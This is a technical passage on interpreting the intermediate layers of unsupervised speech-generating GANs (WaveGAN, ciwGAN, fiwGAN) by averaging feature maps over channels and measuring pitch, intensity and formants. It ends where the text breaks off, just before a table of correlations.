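# Interpreting unsupervised convolutional networks through feature-map statistics over time

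## Convolutional networks that learn from sound without labels

A convolutional neural network is a model that processes images, sound or other ordered data by passing small learned filters over them in successive layers. Most such networks learn from labels. For example, each recording may be labeled with the word it contains, and training adjusts the filters until the network's output matches the label. An unsupervised network learns from the recordings alone. It can still learn to distinguish words, but its training task gives little indication of what any one layer has learned.

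The linguist Gašper Beguš and the cognitive scientist Alan Zhou developed a way to interpret the intermediate layers of networks that work on raw speech. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (2021), they average the outputs of all the filters in a layer at each moment and analyse the resulting series as a phonetician would analyse a recording. Their networks are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by producing artificial sound and comparing it with real sound.

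### The sound of one word

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. Recordings in this work are usually sampled at 16 kHz, or 16,000 numbers per second.

To say the [s] in the English word "spit", a speaker forces air through a narrow gap behind the upper teeth, which produces frication, or noise with no repeating pattern. The lips then shut for the [p]. During this stop closure, almost no sound comes out and the waveform is nearly flat. When the lips open, the vocal folds start to vibrate for the vowel and the waveform begins to repeat, perhaps 120 times a second in a low voice and 200 or more in a high one. This rate is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. The throat and mouth also strengthen some of the higher frequencies in the voice, and these resonances are called formants. The lowest two, F1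 and F2, largely identify the vowel. For the vowel of "spit", they are near 400 and 2,000 Hz in a man's voice. The vowel ends with another closure, for the [t].

The acoustic envelope is the slow rise and fall of a sound's intensity, which can be drawn as a line along the peaks of the waveform. The line would rise for the [s], drop at the closure of the [p] and rise again for the vowel. The envelope changes a few times a second, whereas F0 reaches hundreds of hertz and the formants hundreds or thousands.

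### Convolution over a waveform

A filter, or kernel, is a short list of weights. To apply a filter of 25 weights to a waveform, the network lays it over the first 25 samples, multiplies each sample by the weight above it and adds up the products. That gives one output value. The filter then moves along by a fixed number of samples, the stride, and the calculation repeats. In symbols, for a waveform $x$, weights $w$, a learned constant $b$ and a stride $s$:

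$$y[t] = b + \sum_{k=0}^{24} w[k]\,x[st+k]$$

The output series $y$ is a feature map. The filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, so if it responds to a burst of noise, it will do so wherever the burst occurs in the word.

Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, and these maps are the layer's channels. From the second layer on, the input therefore has many channels. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that each filter then has a separate set of weights for each input channel, and the layer sums the results point by point. Every new feature map therefore draws on all the maps of the previous layer.

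The stride determines how much shorter the series becomes. For an input of length $i$, a filter of length $k$ and $p$ zeros added at each end, Dumoulin and Visin give the output length as

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i+2p-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With 16,384 input samples, 25 weights, a stride of 4 and eleven zeros added at each end, the output has 4,096 values, a quarter of the input length. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to each value. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and leaky ReLU shrinks them, for instance to a fifth of their size. Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.

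A network that produces sound has to turn a short series into a long one instead, and it does this with transposed convolution. With a stride of 4, a transposed convolution in effect places three zeros between neighboring values and then passes a filter over the stretched series, so that 16 time points become 64. Some authors call this "deconvolution", but Dumoulin and Visin advise against the name because the operation restores the length of an earlier series, not its values.

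The inserted zeros also create copies of the existing frequencies, shifted upwards. Engineers normally try to remove such copies when resampling sound, but a generator may depend on them for fine detail. In *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018) got poor audio when they replaced the zeros with smooth linear or cubic interpolation.

### WaveGAN and its layers

Donahue and colleagues introduced WaveGAN, the network Beguš and Zhou built on, by flattening an existing image GAN to one dimension. They replaced its 5-by-5-pixel filters with filters 25 samples long and increased the stride from 2 to 4. The network has to cover more samples because sound repeats over long stretches. At 16 kHz, a single cycle of a 440 Hz tone takes more than 36 samples.

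WaveGAN's generator starts from 100 latent variables, which are random numbers between −1 and 1. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, turns them into 1,024 channels of 16 time points each. *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš, 2025) describes this first feature map as a sum of 100 weight matrices, one for each latent variable, scaled by that variable's value. Each weight in this layer is tied to a particular time point in the word, while the convolutional filters that follow apply the same weights across time. *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (Ferenc Šegedin, 2025) uses this difference to separate the order of sounds in whole words from dependencies between neighbouring sounds.

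Four transposed convolutions then lengthen the series to 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 time points, and a fifth produces the sound, which is 16,384 samples long, or just over a second. The discriminator network, which scores sounds as real or generated, passes through the same lengths in reverse.

| Time points | Points per second | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 16 | fully connected layer, 1,024 channels | Conv5, 1,024 channels |
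| 64 | 62.5 | Conv1, 512 channels | Conv4, 512 channels |
| 256 | 250 | Conv2, 256 channels | Conv3, 256 channels |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | Conv3, 128 channels | Conv2, 128 channels |
| 4,096 | 4,000 | Conv4, 64 channels | Conv1, 64 channels |
| 16,384 | 16,000 | the generated sound | the sound it receives |

Layer numbers start at each network's input, so Conv1 is the coarsest convolutional layer in the generator and the finest in the discriminator.

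### How a GAN learns

At the start of training, the weights are random and the generator produces noise. The discriminator receives both this noise and real recordings and returns a single score for each. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real sounds from generated ones, and adjusts the generator so that its sounds score more like real ones. The generator never receives a recording, and its only information about the data is the direction in which a change to its output would raise the score.

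In the first GANs, from 2014, the discriminator's score was the probability that an item was real. This made training unstable, because once the discriminator separates real from generated data almost perfectly, small changes in the output hardly change its score, and the generator gets almost no information about how to improve. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) proposed reducing the Wasserstein distance instead. If the real and generated data are two heaps of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels.

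Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the Wasserstein distance with two parallel lines of points a distance $\theta$ apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is $|\theta|$, which shrinks as the lines get closer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure behind the first GANs, equals log 2 whenever the lines are apart and zero only when they coincide, so it doesn't show whether a small move has brought them closer.

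WaveGAN adopts the Wasserstein version. Beguš and Zhou write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta_G}\max_{\theta_D}\;\mathbb{E}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}[D(G(z))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $x$ is a real recording, $z$ the latent variables, $G(z)$ the generated sound, $D$ the discriminator's score, and $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ the weights of the two networks. The formula is the average score of real sounds minus the average score of generated ones. Training updates the discriminator to widen this gap and the generator to narrow it. The gap approximates the Wasserstein distance only if the scores of two sounds never differ by more than the sounds do. A penalty during training keeps the discriminator close to that limit. WaveGAN updates the discriminator five times for each generator update.

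Transposed convolutions leave a faint pitched noise in generated sounds, always at the same phase, so a discriminator could reject the sounds just by detecting that noise. To prevent this, Donahue and colleagues randomly shift the discriminator's feature maps by up to two samples in either direction, which they call phase shuffle.

WaveGAN was trained on 5.3 hours of unlabelled recordings of many speakers saying the digits "zero" to "nine". Human listeners agreed with an automatic classifier on the digit in 58% of the generated sounds, compared with 95% for real recordings and 10% expected from guessing. The generator learned to produce recognisable words, but nothing in its training linked specific latent variables to specific words.

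### Codes for words: ciwGAN and fiwGAN

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) had addressed this problem for images. It split the generator's input into random noise $z$ and a latent code $c$ meant to represent the main categories in the data. An ordinary GAN is not penalised for ignoring such a code, so InfoGAN rewarded mutual information between the code and the output, which is the amount by which knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the code. Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so an extra network, Q, estimated the code from the output, and its accuracy set a lower bound on the mutual information. With a ten-way code and unlabelled images of handwritten digits, the codes matched the ten digits with an error of 5%.

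Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, brought the idea to speech. CiwGAN, short for Categorical InfoWaveGAN, is WaveGAN with a Q-network added. In InfoGAN, Q shares its convolutional layers with the discriminator. In ciwGAN it is a separate network of the same shape, and Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Intermediate Convolutional Layers in Unsupervised Acoustic Word Classification*, stress what follows from this: the Q-network is a word classifier that has only ever received generated sounds in training. The full objective, from Beguš and Zhou's paper on the generator, adds one term to that of WaveGAN:

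$$\min_{\theta_G,\theta_Q}\max_{\theta_D}\;\mathbb{E}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}[D(G(z,c))]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(G(z,c))]$$

The last term contains the logarithm of the probability that the Q-network assigns to the correct code, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Both the generator and the Q-network improve their result when that probability goes up. (Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning, is unrelated despite the name. The loss that Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš print for the Q-network is in fact the one for Q-learning.)

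Beguš's first experiment used five words, "oily", "rag", "suit", "water" and "year", cut from TIMIT, a corpus of American English with more than 600 speakers. The generator received 95 random variables and a one-hot code, which is four zeros and a single 1, such as [0, 0, 0, 0, 1]. It produces about a second of sound, which the discriminator scores, and the Q-network returns a probability for each of the five codes. If the sound bore no relation to the code, the Q-network could do no better than one correct answer in five. The generator can raise that rate by making the code audible, but the discriminator's score falls if the result stops resembling speech. The easiest solution is for the code to select a difference already present in the recordings, and the differences between the five words are large and consistent. After training, Beguš set the fifth position of the code to 2, beyond its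 training range, and a phonetically trained listener transcribed 98 of 100 outputs as "rag". Other words were less consistently linked to their codes. For example, the code for "suit" produced that word in 72 of 100 outputs.

Beguš counts two elements that are still supervised: someone cut the words out of continuous speech by hand, and the model works best when the number of codes equals the number of words. The objective itself does not include words. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) point out that one cannot predict what the codes will encode, and that it could just as well be the speaker's identity. Of their three models of Mandarin syllables, only the one trained on male voices linked its four codes to the four tones with any consistency.

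FiwGAN (Featural InfoWaveGAN) replaces ciwGAN's one-hot code, which needs one position per class, with a binary code, in which $n$ positions distinguish $2^n$ classes. Four words need four positions in ciwGAN but only two in fiwGAN, with the codes [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. The Q-network estimates each position separately instead of choosing one class from a list. For the whole of TIMIT, which has 6,229 different words, Beguš used 13 positions, enough for 8,192 classes. Some frequent words ended up with several codes. Because words can share a value at one position, a position may also come to represent something smaller than a word, much as linguists describe speech sounds by shared features.

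### Why speech, and what remains hidden

Speech has practical advantages for studying what such a network has learned. Phoneticians have long described the units of speech, and they have standard ways of measuring F0, intensity, duration and formants in a recording. The same measurements apply to any series of values over time, including one from a network's intermediate layers.

Speech also follows rules of known difficulty. Beguš and Zhou give the example of "pit", where a puff of air follows the [p], and "spit", where the preceding [s] prevents it. A network that only learned to produce good [p] sounds would get one of the two words wrong. Other languages have harder patterns, such as copying the start of a word, so that *para* becomes *papara* and *tara* becomes *tatara*. Because the prefix has no fixed sound, a network has to learn to copy.

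Methods for explaining networks usually start from an output whose meaning is known, such as the score for one class, and work backwards. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, observe that networks trained without labels often lack such a starting point, because their output is a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A ciwGAN generator is a partial exception, because a listener can establish which word goes with which code, and the sound it produces can be analyzed acoustically. The generator turns the code into sound through four convolutional layers with 960 feature maps, and neither the code nor the training objective specifies what any of these maps should represent. The remaining question is at which layer the envelope, the pitch, the vowel or the silence of a [p] first appears, and in what form.

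## Turning a layer's feature maps into one time series

When WaveGAN's generator produces a sound, each of its layers holds a grid of numbers, with one row per channel and one column per time point. In Conv4, the last layer before the output waveform, the grid has 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Researchers most often display such a layer by stacking its rows into an image. Beguš and Zhou tried this and could see the regular pulses of the vowel in Conv4, but little more. They then averaged each column to get a single series of 4,096 values, which they could lay over the waveform and compare moment by moment.

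### From a sound to a measurement

To get feature maps from a generator, the researcher chooses the latent variables, runs the network and saves every layer's feature maps along with the generated sound. For a discriminator or Q-network, the researcher feeds in a recording. Beguš and Zhou used recordings withheld from training and rescaled them to match the generator's output. They also switched off phase shuffle, which can shift the feature maps in the Q-network's Conv4 layer by up to 32 milliseconds.

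The next step is to average the maps. If a layer has $n$ feature maps $C_1$ to $C_n$, the channel average is the time series

$$t = \frac{1}{n}\,(C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n)$$

where the addition works point by point, so $t$ is as long as each map.

Beguš and Zhou average the maps after ReLU or leaky ReLU. Before that step, each map is the output of a linear filter, so averaging hundreds of maps would give the same result as applying a single filter with averaged weights. After ReLU, a map contributes only when its filter's output is positive, so the average reflects how many channels are active and how strongly. Many image networks use batch normalization to bring their channels to a common scale during training. WaveGAN omits it, so a channel with large values can count for much more in the average than one with small values.

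The generator uses ReLU, so its channel averages are never negative, while a waveform has both positive and negative values. *Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem* (Beguš, Zhou and Zhao, 2023) compares the timing of peaks in the two after taking the absolute value of the waveform, so that its negative peaks also count. The discriminator and Q-network use leaky ReLU, so their averages can be negative.

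The series is still shorter than the sound, so Beguš and Zhou stretch it to 16,384 points by linear interpolation, which places new points on a straight line between neighbouring values. For Conv4 this adds three points in each gap, so 0 and 2 become 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. For the generator's Conv1 it adds 255. To save the result as an audio file, they also lower any value above 1 to 1, which flattens those peaks. The file then opens in Praat, a program phoneticians use to analyse recordings.

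To measure duration, Beguš and Zhou marked the start and end of the vowel by hand, separately in the generated sound and the Conv4 series. For F0 and intensity, they took the boundaries from the sound alone and applied them to the layers, which is possible because every layer spans the same 1.024 seconds. In their first experiment, a Praat script measured F0 and intensity at ten evenly spaced points in each vowel, with the F0 range set to 60–300 Hz. In a later experiment, another script estimated F1 and F2.

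Beguš and Zhou then correlated the values from the layer with those from the sound. Pearson's correlation, $r$, is 1 if two sets of values rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. It ignores differences of scale, which is useful here because channel averages are small. In one plot, they had to multiply the Conv3 series by 7 and the Conv4 series by 10 to make them comparable in size to the waveform. They pooled the values from all sounds into one correlation, so 25 vowels with ten values each give 250 pairs. However, neighbouring values from the same vowel are similar, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 250 independent observations. $r$ may also be high mainly because some sounds have a higher pitch than others, even if the layer follows the pitch within each vowel poorly.

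### What the average cancels

In a layer with two channels and four time points, the first channel might be [0, 2, 0, 2] and the second [2, 0, 2, 0]. Both alternate between 0 and 2, but they are out of step, so their average is [1, 1, 1, 1] and the rhythm is lost. Two channels that stayed at 1 throughout would give the same average.

The L2 norm over channels is the square root of the sum of the squared channel values at one time point. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean and can be computed over channels or over time.

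| Statistic | Out of step: [0, 2, 0, 2] and [2, 0, 2, 0] | In step: [0, 2, 0, 2] twice | Steady: [1, 1, 1, 1] twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over channels | [1, 1, 1, 1] | [0, 2, 0, 2] | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| L2 norm over channels | [2, 2, 2, 2] | [0, 2.83, 0, 2.83] | [1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41] |
| Variance over channels | [1, 1, 1, 1] | [0, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Average over time, per channel | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
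| Variance over time, per channel | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The average over time is the same in all three cases. The variance over time separates the steady channels from the alternating ones, but gives no information about when the changes happen or whether the channels are in step. The three statistics taken over channels are related: at any time point,

$$\text{norm}^2 = n\,(\text{average}^2 + \text{variance})$$

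If two layers have the same channel average, the one with activity concentrated in fewer channels tends to have the higher norm. In the example, this concentration raises the norm from 1.41 to 2, but the norm still shows no rhythm when the channels are out of phase.

The rhythm cancels completely in this example because it is the fastest the series can represent. With a slower rhythm, some variation remains after ReLU. Suppose one channel follows a sine wave and another follows the same wave upside down. ReLU keeps the upper half of each, so their average has two bumps per cycle instead of one. A voice with an F0 of 120 Hz would then produce a ripple at 240 Hz. Beguš and Zhou often found doubled or halved F0 values when they measured the layers of a ciwGAN generator. Opposed channels could be one reason, although pitch trackers make the same errors on ordinary speech.

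If many channels follow the wave at delays spread evenly over the cycle, the average is flat again. Its height still depends on the strength of the wave. For a wave of amplitude $A$, the average after ReLU is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} A\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{A}{\pi}$$

or about a third of the amplitude. A rhythm in the channel average is therefore good evidence that the layer carries this rhythm, while a flat average doesn't show that the layer lacks it.

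Beguš and Zhou compared the channel average with single feature maps in Conv4 of a WaveGAN that produces syllables with or without an initial [s]. They generated 500 syllables of each kind, averaged each map over all 1,000, and clustered the maps into two groups. One group was active almost exclusively during the [s], and the other was active through the rest of the syllable too. Single maps behaved erratically from one sound to the next, but Beguš and Zhou found no speech property in them that the channel average misrepresented. This is reasonable support for using the average to study slow events such as the noise of an [s]. The support is weaker for pitch, because averaging over 1,000 sounds removes the individual vibrations of the vowel whether or not the channels are in step. They also plotted single maps for individual sounds, but too few to show how often channels cancel each other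 out.

### The highest frequency a layer can carry

A time series needs at least two points per cycle to represent an oscillation, one for the peak and one for the trough. The highest frequency it can represent, called the Nyquist limit, is therefore half its sampling rate. Each layer's series covers 1.024 seconds, so the number of points in it determines the limit. Conv3, for example, has 1,024 points, which gives a sampling rate of 1,000 points per second and a limit of 500 Hz.

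| Generator layer | Time points | Nyquist limit | What can appear as an oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 64 | about 31 Hz | the envelope |
| Conv2 | 256 | 125 Hz | also the F0 of a low voice |
| Conv3 | 1,024 | 500 Hz | also the F0 of most voices and a low F1 |
| Conv4 | 4,096 | 2,000 Hz | also F1 generally and F2 in many vowels |
| The sound | 16,384 | 8,000 Hz | all of these and much of the noise of [s] |

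Beguš and Zhou give slightly higher limits of 128, 512 and 2,048 Hz for Conv2 to Conv4, because they halve the number of points as if the sound lasted exactly one second. They conclude that Conv2 cannot represent F0 directly. This holds for most voices, though the F0 of a 120 Hz voice would fall just below the limit. The discriminator and Q-network have the same limits in reverse order, plus a Conv5 layer with 16 points and a limit of about 8 Hz.

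After a series is stretched to 16,384 points, any frequencies above its original limit are artifacts. They are shifted copies of existing frequencies, which linear interpolation weakens but does not remove, as Donahue and colleagues note. Any formant that Praat finds above 2,000 Hz in a stretched Conv4 series is therefore a product of the stretching.

A property above the limit can still be present in another form. Suppose a channel in Conv3 has a steady value of 1, and the next filter has the weights [1, 0, −1, 0]. With a stride of 4, each Conv3 value adds one copy of these weights to the following layer, and the copies form the repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. Conv4 has 4,000 points per second, so this is an oscillation at 1,000 Hz, twice the limit of Conv3. The level of the Conv3 channel sets the strength of this oscillation, though the channel itself does not oscillate. WaveGAN's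 real filters have 25 weights, so neighbouring copies overlap and add up, but a steady level can produce an oscillation in the same way.

*Time series saliency maps* (2025) describes a small network that takes a cosine wave as input. Its single convolutional layer has two channels, each of which lets through only one class of frequencies. ReLU and an average over time then reduce each channel to one number, which is close to zero if the filter blocks the wave and otherwise reflects the wave's amplitude. The two numbers are enough to identify the class of frequency in the input, although averaging has removed the oscillation.

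A similar shift occurs in the Q-network. Beguš and Zhou compared the [s] of "ask" with the "sh" sound of "wash". Most of the energy of both sounds is above 2,000 Hz, so even Conv1 cannot represent it directly. In Conv1, the channel averages for the two sounds followed curves of different shape. In Conv4, the curves no longer differed significantly in shape, but they did in height, according to Beguš and Zhou's regression (a GAMM).

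A network could also carry F0 at a fixed fraction of its true rate. At half the rate, a 200 Hz voice would fit into Conv2. Beguš and Zhou saw no sign of this. Halving every value doesn't change a correlation, so their test would have detected it if their pitch tracker had found the slower rhythm. But the test can't detect F0 encoded as a pattern across channels, such as some channels being active for high voices and others for low ones, because it averages the channels together. Averaging discards the most detail in the generator's early layers, which can carry the least as an oscillation but have plenty of room for such patterns. It replaces 512 numbers with one in Conv1, compared with 64 in Conv4.

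### Statistics from earlier studies

Researchers had reduced the feature maps of sound networks to simpler statistics before Beguš and Zhou, usually to answer different questions. In *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug, Knaebel and Stober (2018) asked whether a network trained to transcribe speech into letters also learns phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. To build a neuron activation profile, they averaged each feature map over many stretches of speech with the same phoneme or letter, instead of averaging over channels, and subtracted the average over the whole data set. Finally, they sorted the values of each map by size.

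Sorting makes profiles comparable even if the phoneme occurs earlier in some recordings than in others, but it discards the order of events, so [0, 2, 0, 2] and [2, 0, 2, 0] both become [0, 0, 2, 2]. A profile keeps each channel's identity and how strongly the channel responds to the group, but not the variation between recordings.

In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) replaced the sorting with alignment to keep more information. They based this on the event-related potential, a method in brain research that averages many recordings of electrical activity, lined up at the moment of a stimulus, so that unrelated activity averages out. A network always gives the same response to the same input, so their averaging instead removes differences between speakers and pronunciations.

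A network's response has no stimulus marker by which to align recordings, so Krug and Stober used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in an activation would change the score of the predicted letter. They centred each recording on the moment when the activation multiplied by the size of the gradient was highest. They then averaged the recordings over the group, subtracted the overall average and scaled down values that had little influence on the prediction.

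At the input, a spectrogram (a chart of the strength of each frequency over time), the profiles were easy to read. Those of two vowels, roughly the ones in "father" and "cat", showed the vowels' usual formants, with one band near 700 Hz for both and a second near 1,200 Hz for "father" and 1,900 Hz for "cat". In deeper layers the order of the channels has no meaning, so Krug and Stober compared profiles by clustering them, and found groups of related phonemes from the tenth of eleven layers on. The aligned profiles keep both channel identity and timing relative to the phoneme, but they need an output whose score can serve as a reference, which many unsupervised networks lack. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021), from the same group, extends the method and notes that the unaligned profiles were sufficient for comparing groups but not for describing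 what a feature map does.

The closest precedent for the channel average is the L2 norm that Harwath and Glass (2019), in *Towards Visually Grounded Sub-Word Speech Unit Discovery*, computed over the 256 channels of one layer. Their network, DAVEnet, learned to match spoken captions with photographs from 400,000 pairs and received no transcriptions. At each frame $n$ of the spectrogram, with $A[n,f]$ as the output of filter $f$, they calculated

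$$e[n] = \sqrt{\sum_{f} A[n,f]^2}$$

in the second convolutional layer. The resulting curve was smooth with distinct peaks, and the peaks tended to fall where one speech sound gives way to the next. On TIMIT, 89% of the peaks were within 20 milliseconds of a boundary that human annotators had marked, and the peaks found 71% of all such boundaries.

To test whether the rest of the network relied on the frames where the L2 norm peaks, Harwath and Glass set all other frames, about 92% of the total, to zero and retrained only the constants of the next layer. The network then placed the right match among its first ten choices 35% of the time, down from 63%. Keeping the same number of random or evenly spaced frames gave worse results. The L2 norm is therefore one of the few summary statistics here with direct evidence that its peaks matter for the network's task.

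The norm keeps the timing of activity but discards which channels are active, so a peak marks a boundary without identifying the sounds on either side. To learn about those sounds, Harwath and Glass took the 256 channel values at each peak and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The first component separated transitions into a vowel from transitions out of one. Beguš and Zhou consider it an advantage that the channel average needs no such further processing. The comparison is a little uneven, because Harwath and Glass didn't need principal components to find the boundaries either. A clearer difference is that DAVEnet works on spectrograms, whose frames are too coarse to show the individual vibrations of a voice.

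Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019), in *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, kept the channels separate and summarised each one over time. They trained a network of 13 convolutional layers on raw recordings of animals and other natural sounds, with labels, and then examined its channels as physiologists examine single neurons. Their test sound was eight seconds of noise that grew louder and softer at a fixed rate. For every channel they measured the average activity over time and the synchrony, which is how closely the activity follows the rhythm of the test sound. For activity $a(t)$, sampling rate $f_s$ and rhythm $f_m$, one can write the synchrony as

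$$\frac{\left|\sum_t a(t)\,e^{2\pi i f_m t/f_s}\right|}{\sum_t a(t)}$$

The measure is 1 if all activity falls at the same point of the cycle and 0 if the activity is steady. For a two-point cycle, [0, 2, 0, 2] and [2, 0, 2, 0] both score 1, so channels that are out of step do not cancel. The measure discards where in the cycle the activity falls, and it requires choosing a rhythm in advance. Using average activity avoids this choice but discards all timing information.

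In the first two layers, neither measure depended on the rate of the rhythm. In the middle layers, many channels followed the rhythm, either up to a certain rate or best at a certain rate. Higher up, the preferred rates fell, and from about the ninth layer on, the average activity of a growing number of channels depended on the rate. Physiologists have described the same change along the auditory pathway of animals. An untrained copy of the network had no clear preference for any rate, so the change came from learning. In layers where activity levels depend on the rate, the average across channels would at most rise or fall with the rate, and it would stay flat if some channels became more active while others became less so.

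## Speech generators read layer by layer

Beguš and Zhou measured channel averages in three generators: a WaveGAN trained on short English syllables, a deeper WaveGAN trained on several hundred words, and a ciwGAN that had learned to copy the first syllable of a word. They generated 25 or 30 sounds from each.

### A WaveGAN that produces syllables

The first generator comes from an earlier experiment in Beguš (2020), *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, which trained WaveGAN on the beginnings of 5,463 words from TIMIT. Of these, 4,930 were a [p], [t] or [k] followed by a vowel, as at the start of "pit", and 533 also had an [s] before the consonant, as in "spit".

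The network only partly learned that the puff of air after the [p] is shorter when an [s] comes first. In the training recordings, the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of the vowel was 2.3 times as long without an [s] as with one. In the generated syllables it was 1.6 times as long, and in 12% of the generated syllables with an [s], the delay was longer than in any training syllable with an [s]. The learning was incomplete partly because Beguš chose a network that was not fully trained, since such a network is easier to compare with a child. Of the five stages of training compared, Beguš used the first at which the sounds were clear enough to measure, after 12,255 steps.

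Beguš and Zhou could make out the whole syllable in the averaged Conv4 series: the noise of the [s], a flat stretch for the closure and the regular pulses of the vowel, all closely aligned with the sound. Across 25 random syllables, vowel duration in Conv4 accounted for 97% of the variation in the sound's vowel duration (adjusted R²). Correlations with the sound were 0.53 for F0 and 0.62 for intensity. In Conv3, the vowel no longer stood out clearly from noise and silence. Some peaks still matched the vibration of the voice, but they were too weak for reliable pitch measurements. The correlation for intensity was 0.39.

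The network's design explains much of the match in duration. Only one transposed convolution separates Conv4 from the sound. Its filters are 25 samples long, so each sample of the sound depends on six or seven neighbouring time points in Conv4, which span about 1.5 milliseconds. A vowel can therefore appear in the sound only if some of the 64 maps vary at almost the same moment as the vowel. The same people also marked the vowel by hand in both series, and seeing a boundary in one can influence where they mark it in the other.

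The design guarantees less for F0. If the sound repeats 200 times a second, some combination of the Conv4 maps must too. But the last layer gives each map its own weights, some positive and some negative, while the channel average counts all maps equally. The correlation of 0.53 therefore measures how well equal weighting preserves a rhythm that Conv4 must contain in some form.

### A deeper WaveGAN trained on words

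To test whether the method works on a larger network, Beguš and Zhou built a WaveGAN with nine intermediate layers instead of four. They trained it on 559,992 recordings of 508 words from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. These were the most common words after the top 78, which were left out because they would have dominated the data. Training lasted 34,577 steps and ended with mode collapse, in which a generator starts to produce only a few kinds of output.

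For this network, Beguš and Zhou measured only F0, at ten points in each voiced stretch of 25 sounds. The correlation between F0 in the layer and F0 in the sound was 0.85 for Conv9, the last layer before the output, then 0.73 for Conv8, 0.25 for Conv7 and 0.15 for Conv6. They treat each pair of layers as equivalent to one layer of the smaller network, so Conv9 and Conv8 correspond to Conv4, and Conv7 and Conv6 to Conv3. If layers are matched this way, F0 becomes hard to find at about the same depth in both networks.

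The Nyquist limit probably does not explain the sharp drop after Conv8. If the ten layers each lengthen the series by the same factor, from 16 points to 16,384, then each layer doubles it. Conv7 would have 2,048 points and Conv6 1,024, with limits of about 1,000 and 500 Hz, high enough for the F0 of almost any speaker. Either the network does not represent F0 as an oscillation in these layers, or the channels oscillate out of phase and averaging them cancels the signal.

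The correlation of 0.85 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it pools all the sounds and LibriSpeech contains both men and women. Suppose half the voices centre on 120 Hz and half on 220 Hz, and each varies by about 10 Hz within a word. A layer that matched the centre of each group but otherwise varied at random by the same amount would still have a pooled correlation of 0.96. Beguš and Zhou did not calculate the correlation within each sound, which would have shown whether the layer follows the pitch of a single word.

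### A ciwGAN that copies syllables

The third generator had learned reduplication, in which a language copies part of a word to change its meaning. Beguš (2020), in *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, trained it on 996 recordings of one American woman saying made-up words. The words came in plain and reduplicated forms, such as *pali* and *papali*, but nothing in the training paired the two. The generator's code could only be [1, 0] or [0, 1], which made it an efficient way to signal whether a word was reduplicated.

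After 15,920 training steps, the generator produced copied forms in 22% of sounds with the code [1, 0] and in 60% with [0, 1]. The difference was larger with higher values, at 2% for [5, 0] and 87% for [0, 5].

A generator could achieve this by learning two separate sets of words. To check for this, Beguš moved the code gradually from one setting to the other while holding all other latent variables fixed. Of 100 such series, 45 changed from a plain word to a copied one. In about 25 of these, the word itself stayed the same, as when *pinu* became *papinu*. In the rest, the change went beyond the added syllable, as when *tiyu* became *dadayi*. With 243 copied forms, a random pairing would almost never have matched.

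A second test used words that start with [s], which had appeared in training only in their plain form. Beguš set the code to [0, 7.25] to force copying, and set a latent variable linked to [s] to 7. The generator copied the [s] in 33 of 100 sounds, producing forms like *sasiyi*. An ordinary WaveGAN trained on the same recordings, without a code or a Q-network, did so in at most 4 of 100 sounds. Training the generator to make the code recoverable seems to have helped, although the comparison used only one network of each type.

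Beguš and Zhou generated 15 sounds with each code and marked every voiced stretch, including voiced consonants. Some copied words have a silent closure in the middle, so the 30 sounds gave 38 stretches. Each layer's intensity correlated with the intensity of the generated sound, from 0.82 in Conv4 down to 0.44 in Conv1. The correlation for F0 was 0.55 in Conv4 and 0.40 in Conv3, but close to zero in earlier layers.

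The formants were harder to interpret. A spectrogram of the averaged Conv4 series showed clear, vowel-like bands, but they only partly matched the formants of the sound. F2 in the layer correlated with F2 in the sound at 0.40. For F1 the correlation was −0.38, so it tended to be low in the layer when it was high in the sound. This is odd because F1 is well within the range of frequencies that Conv4 can carry. The measurement may be the cause, since formant trackers are designed to find several resonances across a wide band, and Conv4 can contain only the lowest two. If the script sometimes labeled F2 as F1, a negative correlation could result, because the vowel [i] has a low F1 and a high F2, while [a] has the reverse. Beguš and Zhou note that formants are difficult to estimate even in clean recordings of people.

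### The envelope first, finer detail later

The table gives all the correlations, with the layers counted back from the audio output. The four columns are Conv9 to Conv6 for the deeper network and Conv4 to Conv1 for the other two.

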